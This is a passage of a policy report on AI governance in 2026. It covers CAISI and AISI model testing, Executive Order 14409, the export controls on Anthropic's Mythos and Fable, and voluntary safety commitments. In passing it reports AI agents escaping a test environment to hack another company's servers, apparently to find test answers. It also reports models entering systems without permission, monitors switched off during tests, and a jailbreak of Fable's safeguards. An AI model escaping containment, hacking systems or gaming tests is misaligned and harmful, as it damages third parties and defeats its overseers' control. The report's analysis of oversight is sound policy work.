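| Could it help someone make a biological weapon? | No | No | No |
| How dangerous must a model be before its developer should withhold it? | No | No | No |

Security measures mostly control who can reach a system and what the system can reach. They work well whenever harm requires crossing a boundary, even if no human attacker is involved. OpenAI's agents had to get out of a test environment and into another company's servers. Tighter network restrictions could have stopped them whether they were following a criminal's orders or looking for the answers to a test. Much of what the agencies already know about containing an untrustworthy employee therefore applies to containing a misbehaving agent.

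Access controls are much less useful when the harm comes from something the system is allowed to do. If a model gives a nurse the wrong dose, nobody has broken in and the nurse was allowed to ask. The customer who asked about pathogens also logged in normally. Preventing these harms depends on the model's knowledge, how its developer trained it and which requests it refuses.

The agencies argue in the 2026 guidance that organisations should manage AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks, because AI systems are fundamentally IT systems. This advice is practical for a company that already has a security team, but it works less well for risks that have no equivalent in IT. For example, a security team knows how to respond to a stolen password, but would not normally include anyone who could judge whether a model's answer about a biological virus was dangerous.

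The guidance does recommend one method that addresses more than attacks, System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it to prevent accidents, and analysts use it to find harm that arises from interactions between parts of a system, even when each part works as designed. The agencies suggest using it for safety and security together. They also warn that gaps in current tests make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. If so, a developer that tests its agents, as the agencies advise, cannot treat a good result as proof that they are secure.

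The last two rows of the table show the most serious omissions, since they concern the harms that could affect the most people. In the 2023 guidelines, "potentially unsafe capabilities" appear only as a subject of a developer's internal records. The agencies recommend protecting those records from attackers, but leave the developer to decide whether to sell a model with such capabilities.

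## Who tests models before release, and who can stop one

The cyber security agencies leave each developer to decide whether a model is too dangerous to sell. Pre-deployment testing, in which someone outside the company examines a model before its release, can provide better evidence for that decision. It involves three jobs: setting the test and the score that counts as dangerous, running the test, and acting on the result by releasing the model, changing it or holding it back.

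One agency does much of this work for American cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration writes safety standards, crash-tests cars and publishes the results, as ABC News noted in contrasting car safety with AI. It can also order a carmaker to recall a dangerous car. In AI, the work is spread across more organizations.

| Arrangement | Who sets the test | Who runs it | Who acts on the result |
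|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's own testing | Developer | Developer, or testers it invites | Developer |
| CAISI's agreements (US) | CAISI | CAISI | Developer |
| Executive order of June 2026 (US) | NSA, Treasury and CISA. The NSA's director decides which models count | Officials from several agencies | Developer |
| Export controls, as used in June 2026 (US) | No published test | Disputed | Commerce Department |
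| AISI's testing (UK) | AISI | AISI | Developer |

The developer has the last word in every row but one, and in that row the Commerce Department acted without a published test.

### CAISI's agreements and its troubles

CAISI made its first testing agreements in 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, pointed out that these agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

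On 5 May 2026 CAISI filled most of the second gap by announcing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It deleted the announcement a few days later. Sources told Gold that the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump was planning. The agreements apparently survived, since Transformer reported that CAISI was still testing frontier models in July. But an agreement that the government doesn't advertise is easier to abandon, because outsiders might never find out if a company stopped sharing its models.

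In June the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Congress began asking why in August, but CAISI had still not resumed publishing by November. This was a serious loss because CAISI had no legal powers. Developers can ignore a private report with little consequence, but a published one can embarrass them or warn their customers.

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director too. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. Transformer reported that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and CAISI has had no permanent director since.

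CAISI reports informally to the White House. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute its findings to please the industry, while others argued that being closer to Trump could bring CAISI attention and money. Both could happen, but the critics' worry is harder to dismiss while CAISI publishes nothing, because nobody outside government could compare what its testers found with what officials later said.

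### How CAISI compares with AISI

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ because Transformer's July 2026 figure includes a federal technology loan to CAISI and the Associated Press's November figure does not. The loan is worth $10 million over two years, so it adds $5 million this year to the $10 million from Congress.

Given those totals, the two published comparisons with Britain imply AISI budgets of about $80 million and a little under $90 million. AISI also has at least 90 staff, three times CAISI's 30.

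AISI's work is more visible than CAISI's in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. Transformer noted that neither card lists any found by CAISI.

This is reasonable evidence that AISI contributes more, but it doesn't show that CAISI found nothing. Developers write the cards and choose what to include, and CAISI may have reported some findings privately. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that both the US government and AISI had helped look for ways around Fable's safeguards before its launch. They and other testers spent thousands of hours on this.

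CAISI can also run some tests that AISI can't. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that only a government can properly test whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. The US government is unlikely to share its secrets with a British institute for such a test. But the work needs experts, and CAISI seems to be losing them. In July, Transformer described Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, as CAISI's head of AI safety; a month later, Gold called him its former senior technical adviser.

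Despite its larger budget, AISI still cannot block a model's release. If its testers had found Fable's safeguards inadequate, they could have told Anthropic and advised ministers, but not kept the model off the market.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, number 14409, created a second American route for testing. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, or standard test, of models' ability to hack, and to design a voluntary framework for early access. Under the White House text, the process works roughly like this:

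1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The NSA's director decides, after consulting officials who include the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, so that they can use it to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

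In the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to the trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as coming before its public release. A bank or power company might then use the model to find and fix flaws in its own systems before criminals could use it to find them.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days for testing, rather than 30. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), Trump rejected that draft over concerns that it would hold back innovation, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, dropped his opposition once the period was shorter. The Brennan Center also says nobody knows what happens if the 30 days end before testing is finished, or if the testers and the developer disagree. Because the scheme is voluntary, the developer can apparently release the model anyway.

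The order's bar on mandatory licensing applies only to the section on early access, so it gives developers limited protection. Elsewhere in the order, Trump preserved the powers agencies already had by law. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic.

### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. It had already shown a draft to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. On 4 August officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but they did not plan to publish it.

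Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes some of the framework's contents, citing people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers models with closed weights, state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. Officials from various parts of the administration would review the model. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, few employees could use it, and detailed logs would record who did.

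These terms exempt open-weight models, even though developers can't withdraw them after release. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which would probably leave out research prototypes like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

In September the non-profit group Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records, with exceptions. Writing for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argued that the executive branch was now choosing which companies could release their products. That overstates the order, which lets a company decline to take part, though a company that had watched the Commerce Department act against Anthropic might reasonably hesitate to decline.

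*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes the first documents from the lawsuit as 132 pages of nearly complete redactions. On 30 October the government refused to release any of a further 30 records, but it provided an index, which *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarised. The index includes the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July, and 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared to receive a model early. The earliest message is from 25 June, so officials were clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework.

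The government has changed its reasons for keeping the framework secret. In August an official defended the secrecy by saying that "just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). In October the government cited an exemption for national security secrets and warned of "grave damage" if it released the records. Officials may have classified the framework between August and October, but they have not explained what makes it so sensitive. The framework was still secret in early November, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

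### The arguments over secrecy and flexibility

The Congressional Research Service said the voluntary scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer did not take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short. It also noted that the order came with no new money, and that a government store of sensitive details about models would attract hackers. The briefing came out in July, before the framework was finished, so it described risks rather than observed failures. The reported exemption for open-weight models has since made the concern about narrow criteria more concrete.

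The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and suitable experts, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the agency whose work they were checking than of the developers.

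There are good reasons to keep part of the test secret. If developers knew the NSA's hacking tasks, they could train their models specifically for them. Publishing the tasks could also show foreign governments which weaknesses American officials worry about.

The government has classified both the test and the threshold for a covered model, and shares the threshold with developers only "as appropriate". The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies. Developers also can't comment on the criteria the way they could on an ordinary federal standard.

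Secrecy is even harder to justify for the framework, which should mostly concern procedure. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision not to publish it "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The government says it took the names of trusted partners from developers' confidential customer lists. That is a fair reason to withhold the names, but not the rules for choosing partners. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what a partner does, which NIST could do without naming any company.

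Some officials defend the loose arrangement as flexible, because AI changes so quickly that detailed rules could soon be outdated. They are right about tests and thresholds, since limits based on computing power became outdated within two years. But questions of procedure, such as who decides, how long they have and how a company can appeal, do not change with each new model.

Officials have not settled who should run the tests. Gold reported that some wanted to send the work through the NSA, while others thought that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would hinder the work.

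### How the Commerce Department stopped Mythos and Fable

In April 2026 Anthropic said its new Mythos model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly. By June it had two newer models, Mythos 5 and a public version called Fable 5, with safeguards intended to block misuse for hacking.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Lutnick ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He gave no reason for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The order applied to foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Taken literally, it also covered the British staff of AISI, who had just helped to test Fable.

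Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could hardly have checked every customer's nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, with which it can require a particular company to get a licence for something the general rules may not cover. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, explained that such a letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. This makes the letter quick to issue but removes an opportunity for someone to object.

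Anthropic believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. The company said the method was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, Fable found a few minor flaws that were already known, and the company said other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in minimising the problem, but more than 80 cyber security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The government did not publish evidence to the contrary.

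Accounts also conflict over who assessed the danger. The Brennan Center wrote that another company had apparently tipped off the government. Kessler denied that the decision rested on a phone call and said it followed an evaluation of the risks. When pressed on whether the export control office had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of the department.

CAISI seems to have tested one of the models a few days earlier, and Fall received a briefing on the model's capabilities. But Transformer reported that CAISI was only peripherally involved in the decision and that its evaluations seemed to have had little influence. Transformer described a struggle among people with access to Trump, including Sacks, the treasury secretary Scott Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. If both accounts are accurate, Kessler pointed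 to the right office for an assessment, but that assessment did not determine the outcome.

Members of Congress could not tell who was in charge either. In a letter of 18 June, they asked what criteria the department was using, how long a decision would take, and who in the administration could restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A published procedure would have answered these questions in advance.

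The legal basis was also uncertain. Export controls traditionally apply to things that leave the country, such as chips or blueprints. When someone in Paris uses Fable, the model stays on a server and only the answer is sent abroad. An essay for the Harvard Law Review's blog called it an unsettled question whether the developer has then "exported" anything. Export control experts told Reuters that the existing rules do not cover remote access. The government could reply that an adversary can do harm with a model's answers without having its weights. That is a good reason to want the power to restrict remote access, but it does not prove that Congress granted that power.

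The department lifted the controls in stages. Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" but kept Fable 5 restricted. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and customers began to regain access to Fable the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments in return.

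OpenAI faced milder pressure around the same time, when the White House asked it to limit its most advanced model to government-approved partners. OpenAI objected that this was not sustainable, but it worked with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 on 9 July. It apparently needed no formal order, since the request carried more weight after a competitor had just had its best models shut down.

Anthropic complied with Lutnick's order but said that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It did not object to the government having the power to stop a model, but wanted officials to use it under a statute, through a transparent, fair process based on technical facts.

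The episode showed that the US government could take a frontier model away from hundreds of millions of people in an evening. But export controls are a poor substitute for the power to stop unsafe models, because they depend on who is using a model rather than how dangerous it is. A developer that could verify its customers' nationality might have kept selling Fable to Americans, including American criminals. The controls would also have done little about OpenAI's hacking test in July if the staff running it were American.

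## What companies have promised and how far they have kept it

The US government rarely stops a model the way it stopped Mythos and Fable. American and British officials usually rely on developers to keep voluntary promises. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI, judged the design of such promises the weakest of the six, and called them "the actually operative governance mechanism for the most capable AI systems in existence". This is one analyst's judgment. It describes the United States and Britain accurately, but it fits the EU less well now that the Commission can enforce the AI Act.

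### The four parts of "voluntary"

An AI company decides whether to make a safety promise, what the promise means, who may check that it is kept, and whether it can later withdraw. Similarly, a restaurant that promises to serve local food decides what counts as local, whether anyone may check its invoices, and when to stop.

Pressure to join a voluntary scheme does not make its terms clearer. Developers can legally decline to join the early-access scheme that Trump set up in June, but the blog post *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* called it "de facto mandatory" because developers would be unwise to refuse. The government kept the terms private, and Nolan (2026) reported the resulting complaints in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. A small developer could therefore have little choice about joining a scheme whose terms it barely knew.

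The table grades four sets of promises. "Weak" means the company can do mostly as it likes on that point, and "strong" would mean an outsider could make it keep its promise.

| Promise | Joining | Meaning | Checking | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Partial. The White House asked, so a refusal would have been conspicuous | Weak. Broad wording | Weak. No one had the job | Partial. The companies meant to continue until regulation arrived, but faced no penalty for stopping |
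| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Partial. Two governments asked | Partial. A deadline for publishing a safety framework, but each company sets its own limits | Weak. Outsiders can read the framework but can't see whether staff follow it | Weak. A company can rewrite its framework |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026 | Weak. Anthropic volunteered it | Partial. Tied to particular capabilities | Weak. Anthropic judged itself | Weak. Anthropic could amend it, and did |
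| Joint Commitment, 2026 | Partial. The president asked | Partial. Four definite steps, with no standard for any of them | Partial. An outside auditor that the company chooses | Weak. No announced penalty |

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September and Apple followed in July 2024.

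The companies promised to have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming), and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect their model weights, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and help people recognise AI-generated sound and images. They agreed to publish reports on what their models could do, research the risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

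The promise to protect model weights was one of the more concrete ones. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* notes that it covered theft by insiders, and that senior American officials had warned that China might try to steal leading companies' models. The government had already briefed the companies on cyber security.

Other promises were so broad that almost any company could claim to have kept them. For example, the signatories committed "generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children, without saying what either would involve. The July text also applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 listed as examples of the best. A company whose models never overtook GPT-4 could have signed it without having to do anything. In September the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced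 model, which mostly fixed this problem.

The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but no one cancelled the commitments, and Congress has not passed a law to replace them, so in principle they still apply.

### How 16 companies scored

The most detailed study of whether the companies kept these promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately answered all 30 for each of the 16 companies. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or about 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The study counted only evidence that the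 companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Nvidia 50%. Apple, which had signed less than six months before the cut-off, came last with 13%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17%. The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, but that can't be right. None of the five companies that scored above zero met all three criteria, so the average could not have exceeded 21%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through their agreements with CAISI.

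The best result, 92% for labelling AI-generated content, is inflated because half the companies did not make models that produce sound or images and so passed most of these questions automatically. The eight that did averaged 84%, which is still good.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, while the other companies averaged 41%. The study cannot show that membership improved any company's behaviour, because the members were also among the largest and most closely watched AI companies, with more staff to write reports and more reason to publish them.

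Wang and colleagues acknowledged the main weakness of their method, which is that a company can keep a promise without telling anyone. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish evidence. A company that protects its weights very well might not describe how, because the description would help thieves, and it would then score zero. Secrecy probably does not explain all the zeros, though, since for each of the three security criteria, at least one company had published enough to satisfy it.

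A researcher who has only the documents can also make the opposite and more worrying error of giving full credit to a company that published a good policy but did not follow it. For example, even an accurate general statement about OpenAI's monitoring would not have revealed that its monitors were off during particular tests in 2026.

The scores also don't show whether the promises changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but a company with a product to sell would do that anyway. Measuring a promise's effect would require knowing what each company did before making it. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment on what they had done about each part of it, which no one had asked them to do in 2023.

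The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index measures the quality of companies' safety work rather than whether they kept a particular promise. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight developers using 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including Meta and xAI, received a D or slightly lower. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI systems that could outmatch people.

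The institute is not a neutral sponsor, because it has campaigned for a pause in AI development, but it left the grading to the panel. The resulting ranking broadly matches that of Wang and colleagues, with the same three developers ahead of Meta. Both groups relied heavily on what companies publish, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. The institute also sent the companies a questionnaire, which could reveal unpublished facts, but only if they chose to answer and did so truthfully.

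### Seoul and the safety frameworks

The next promises were more demanding, at least as written. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced commitments from 16 companies, including xAI and the Chinese developer now called Z.ai. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

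A safety framework is a company's written plan for dangerous capabilities. The company names a capability in advance, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and chooses a test for it. If a model reaches that threshold, the company must put specified safeguards in place before continuing. Companies set the limit in advance so that managers don't have to set it when a model is finished and customers are waiting.

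The deadline made part of the Seoul promise easy to check. In March 2025, METR listed 12 companies with published frameworks, but only 10 were among the original 16 signatories, and xAI's framework was a draft. Some signatories had therefore missed the simplest requirement, and the only consequence was that outsiders could point this out.

It is much harder to establish whether a company follows its framework. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without publishing details of its safety tests at the same time. The company replied that it was keeping them. Both sides could hold their position because the signatories had promised transparency without setting deadlines for their reports, and the governments had appointed nobody to rule on the dispute.

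Companies can also change their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly announce any adjustment. But the provision makes OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on what its least careful competitor does.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

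Anthropic published a framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. The company promised that if its models' capabilities outpaced its safety measures, it would pause training more powerful models until the measures caught up. This promise applied regardless of what other developers did.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed that commitment. The third version of its policy separates what the company will do alone from what it believes the whole industry should do, and much of what it had promised became a recommendation. According to Time magazine, Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

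Anthropic's main argument was that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do useful safety research on the strongest models. It also said that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had been slow to act. It added that, without government help, one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards in the old policy, such as protecting model weights from the most capable foreign intelligence services.

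The last reason is a good one for changing a requirement, because a promise that is impossible to keep protects nobody. The argument about competitors is harder to accept. Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and a promise to pause only matters when the company has something to lose by pausing. If a company may withdraw such a promise once competitors make it hard to keep, the promise was always conditional on competition, and outsiders who relied on the original wording were mistaken about what they had been promised.

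The new policy improved on the old one in some respects. Anthropic promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and to submit some of those reports to outside review. Outsiders may learn more about Anthropic's models than before, but they have less assurance about what the company will do if the risks are high. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, welcomed the emphasis on reporting but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually with no single moment that caused alarm.

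Harsher criticism came in November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signatories accused Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and that the organisers also cited the February decision. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably did not agree on what Anthropic should do instead, but the charge of inconsistency could be valid even if they disagreed about that.

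Anthropic had already answered that charge in February, when Kaplan told Time that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors were "blazing ahead". On this view, a company can consistently warn about a race while taking part in it, because its withdrawal would not end the race. Amodei's call in September for developers to slow down together follows the same reasoning.

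The reply is coherent, and it may be correct about what one company could achieve by pausing alone. But it gives the public a reason to want a rule that applies to every developer, and it doesn't justify relying on Anthropic's remaining promises if keeping them starts to hurt the company. Anthropic did at least announce and explain the change, although a company that kept the old wording and quietly ignored it would have scored better in a study of public documents.

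### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The newest set of promises is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it on 29 September with the leaders of six companies. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

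The accord followed a summer in which Anthropic reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents of their own (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). It has one page of text and one page of signatures. The signatories state that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and agree to four steps. The quotations in the table come from Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), and Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the fourth step in full.

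| Step | What each company agreed to do | What the step leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", in areas such as cyber security, biosecurity and chemical threats. Ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" | How bad a result must be before the company stops |
| Internal checks | "Empower an internal team" to ensure that the controls and monitoring work and that problems get fixed | Whether the team can halt a test or a release |
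| Outside audit | Have an "independent external auditor or evaluator" assess whether the controls and monitoring are "operating as intended" | What the auditor may see, and who may read the findings |
| Board oversight | Give an independent committee of the board the job of receiving reports from all these teams and auditors, and of ensuring that problems get fixed | What happens if the chief executive disagrees |

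Alignment here means how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developer intended.

These steps are more specific than most of the 2023 commitments, and they are directly relevant to what went wrong at OpenAI. An auditor who asked in June whether the company's monitors were running on its hacking tests would have learned that they were not. But the first step covers monitoring in training and deployment, and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test of a model it never planned to release. A company could argue that the monitoring promise doesn't cover such tests, although it would still have broken the promise about hacking.

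The companies were already taking some of the accord's measures or had previously promised them, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). For example, OpenAI's board already had a Safety and Security Committee when the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. So the accord's fourth step does little unless the committee hears about problems in time.

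The phrase "operating as intended" also limits the audits, because auditors compare a company's controls with the company's own intentions. If the company intended to check its models for dangerous biological knowledge once a year, and did so, the auditor could report that the control was working. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness. However, the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could eventually give auditors a firmer benchmark.

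Under Rost's test of accountability, someone must be able to see what the company does, require it to justify itself, and impose consequences. An auditor and a board committee could meet the first two conditions if the company cooperates, but the third is doubtful. A committee can recommend dismissing a reckless chief executive, but at Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and could replace the directors who made the recommendation.

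No one outside the companies clearly has that power under the accord either. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, described it as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments. Asked about misuse, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which pursues deceptive companies.

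Trump said that under the accord the companies are "going to be policing each other", because their businesses are at stake if something goes wrong (Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rivals do have an interest in exposing one another's failures, but none of the four steps lets one company see another's audit, so they would mostly be policing failures that had already become public.

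Trump also said that someone would soon oversee the agreement, and spoke of a committee of about 10 people to "watch over the whole enterprise". The committee was only an idea under consideration, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced within days, is meant to coordinate and consult rather than check whether the six companies have kept their four promises.

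A government overseer would also need some independence from the companies. The Straits Times reported that Greg and Anna Brockman gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. There is no evidence that the donation affected the accord, but the donation is still a reason to prefer an overseer whom the president cannot dismiss at will.

Commentators disagreed mainly about what should follow the accord, rather than about its contents. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) considered it largely a positive step towards self-regulation that left other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thought that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Those in the room also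 differed, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei called the accord only "a start", whereas David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Sacks is right in one sense of the word, because the companies accepted, in documents their leaders signed, a duty to prevent future harm. They accepted no new liability, and they made themselves accountable mainly to auditors they choose and to their existing boards.

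The signatories of the 2026 accord acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the four steps into "laws or regulations", and said they would take the steps regardless. But they set no date for taking them, so a company that has not yet hired an auditor can say it is still looking for one. The Seoul signatories had a deadline, which allowed METR to count those that missed it.

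## Why voluntary guidance falls short, and when it works

A company that has promised to hire an auditor still has to decide when to spend the money. That decision depends largely on how much the company itself benefits from being careful, and most of the benefits of AI safety go to other people.

### A precaution that pays for everyone except the developer

Suppose a developer could run an extra round of safety tests before releasing a model. The tests would cost $4 million and prevent $10 million in expected harm (the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability). Most of this harm would fall on strangers, and the developer would bear only $2 million of it, perhaps through refunds and repairs. Testing would therefore leave society $6 million better off but the developer $2 million worse off. Saeri and colleagues noted the same mismatch between those most responsible for AI risks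 and those most vulnerable to them.

The developer can learn from guidance that the tests exist and how to run them. This helps a developer that didn't know, but one that already knew still loses 2 by testing.

A fine can make testing cheaper than skipping the tests. If a regulator has a 25% chance of detecting a developer that skips them, a fine of *F* raises the expected cost of skipping from 2 to 2 + 0.25 × *F*. That is more than the cost of testing, which is 4, when the fine exceeds 8. Liability can have the same effect. If the developer has to bear a share *s* of the harm, skipping the tests costs it 10 × *s*, which is more than 4 once the share exceeds 40%.

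| What the developer faces | Cost of testing | Expected cost of not testing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance alone | 4 | 2 | Skip the tests |
| A fine of 8 and a 25% chance of detection | 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 | No difference |
| A fine of 12 and a 25% chance of detection | 4 | 2 + 3 = 5 | Test |
| A fine of 5 and a 50% chance of detection | 4 | 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 | Test |
| Liability for half the harm | 4 | 5 | Test |
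| Guidance, and customers who pay 3 more for a tested model | 4 − 3 = 1 | 2 | Test |

Liability works less well for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. An expected harm of 10 could be a 1% chance of a disaster costing 1,000. If the developer is worth only 300, its expected loss is at most 3 even if the law makes it liable for everything, so it would still skip tests that cost more than that. A fine of 12 for not testing avoids this problem, because the developer can pay it before any disaster happens.

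These numbers are invented, and nobody can estimate the expected harm from a real model this precisely. The calculation also leaves out a lot. A careless developer may lose its reputation, engineers who disapprove may leave, and managers may want to do the right thing. As the last row shows, customers can make testing worthwhile without any law, but only if they can tell which models the developer has tested.

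Competition, however, discourages testing. If a rival skips the tests, releases its model first and takes business worth 3, testing costs the careful developer 7 instead of 4. A promise by one company can't remove this extra cost, but a rule that binds both can.

### How voluntary schemes go wrong

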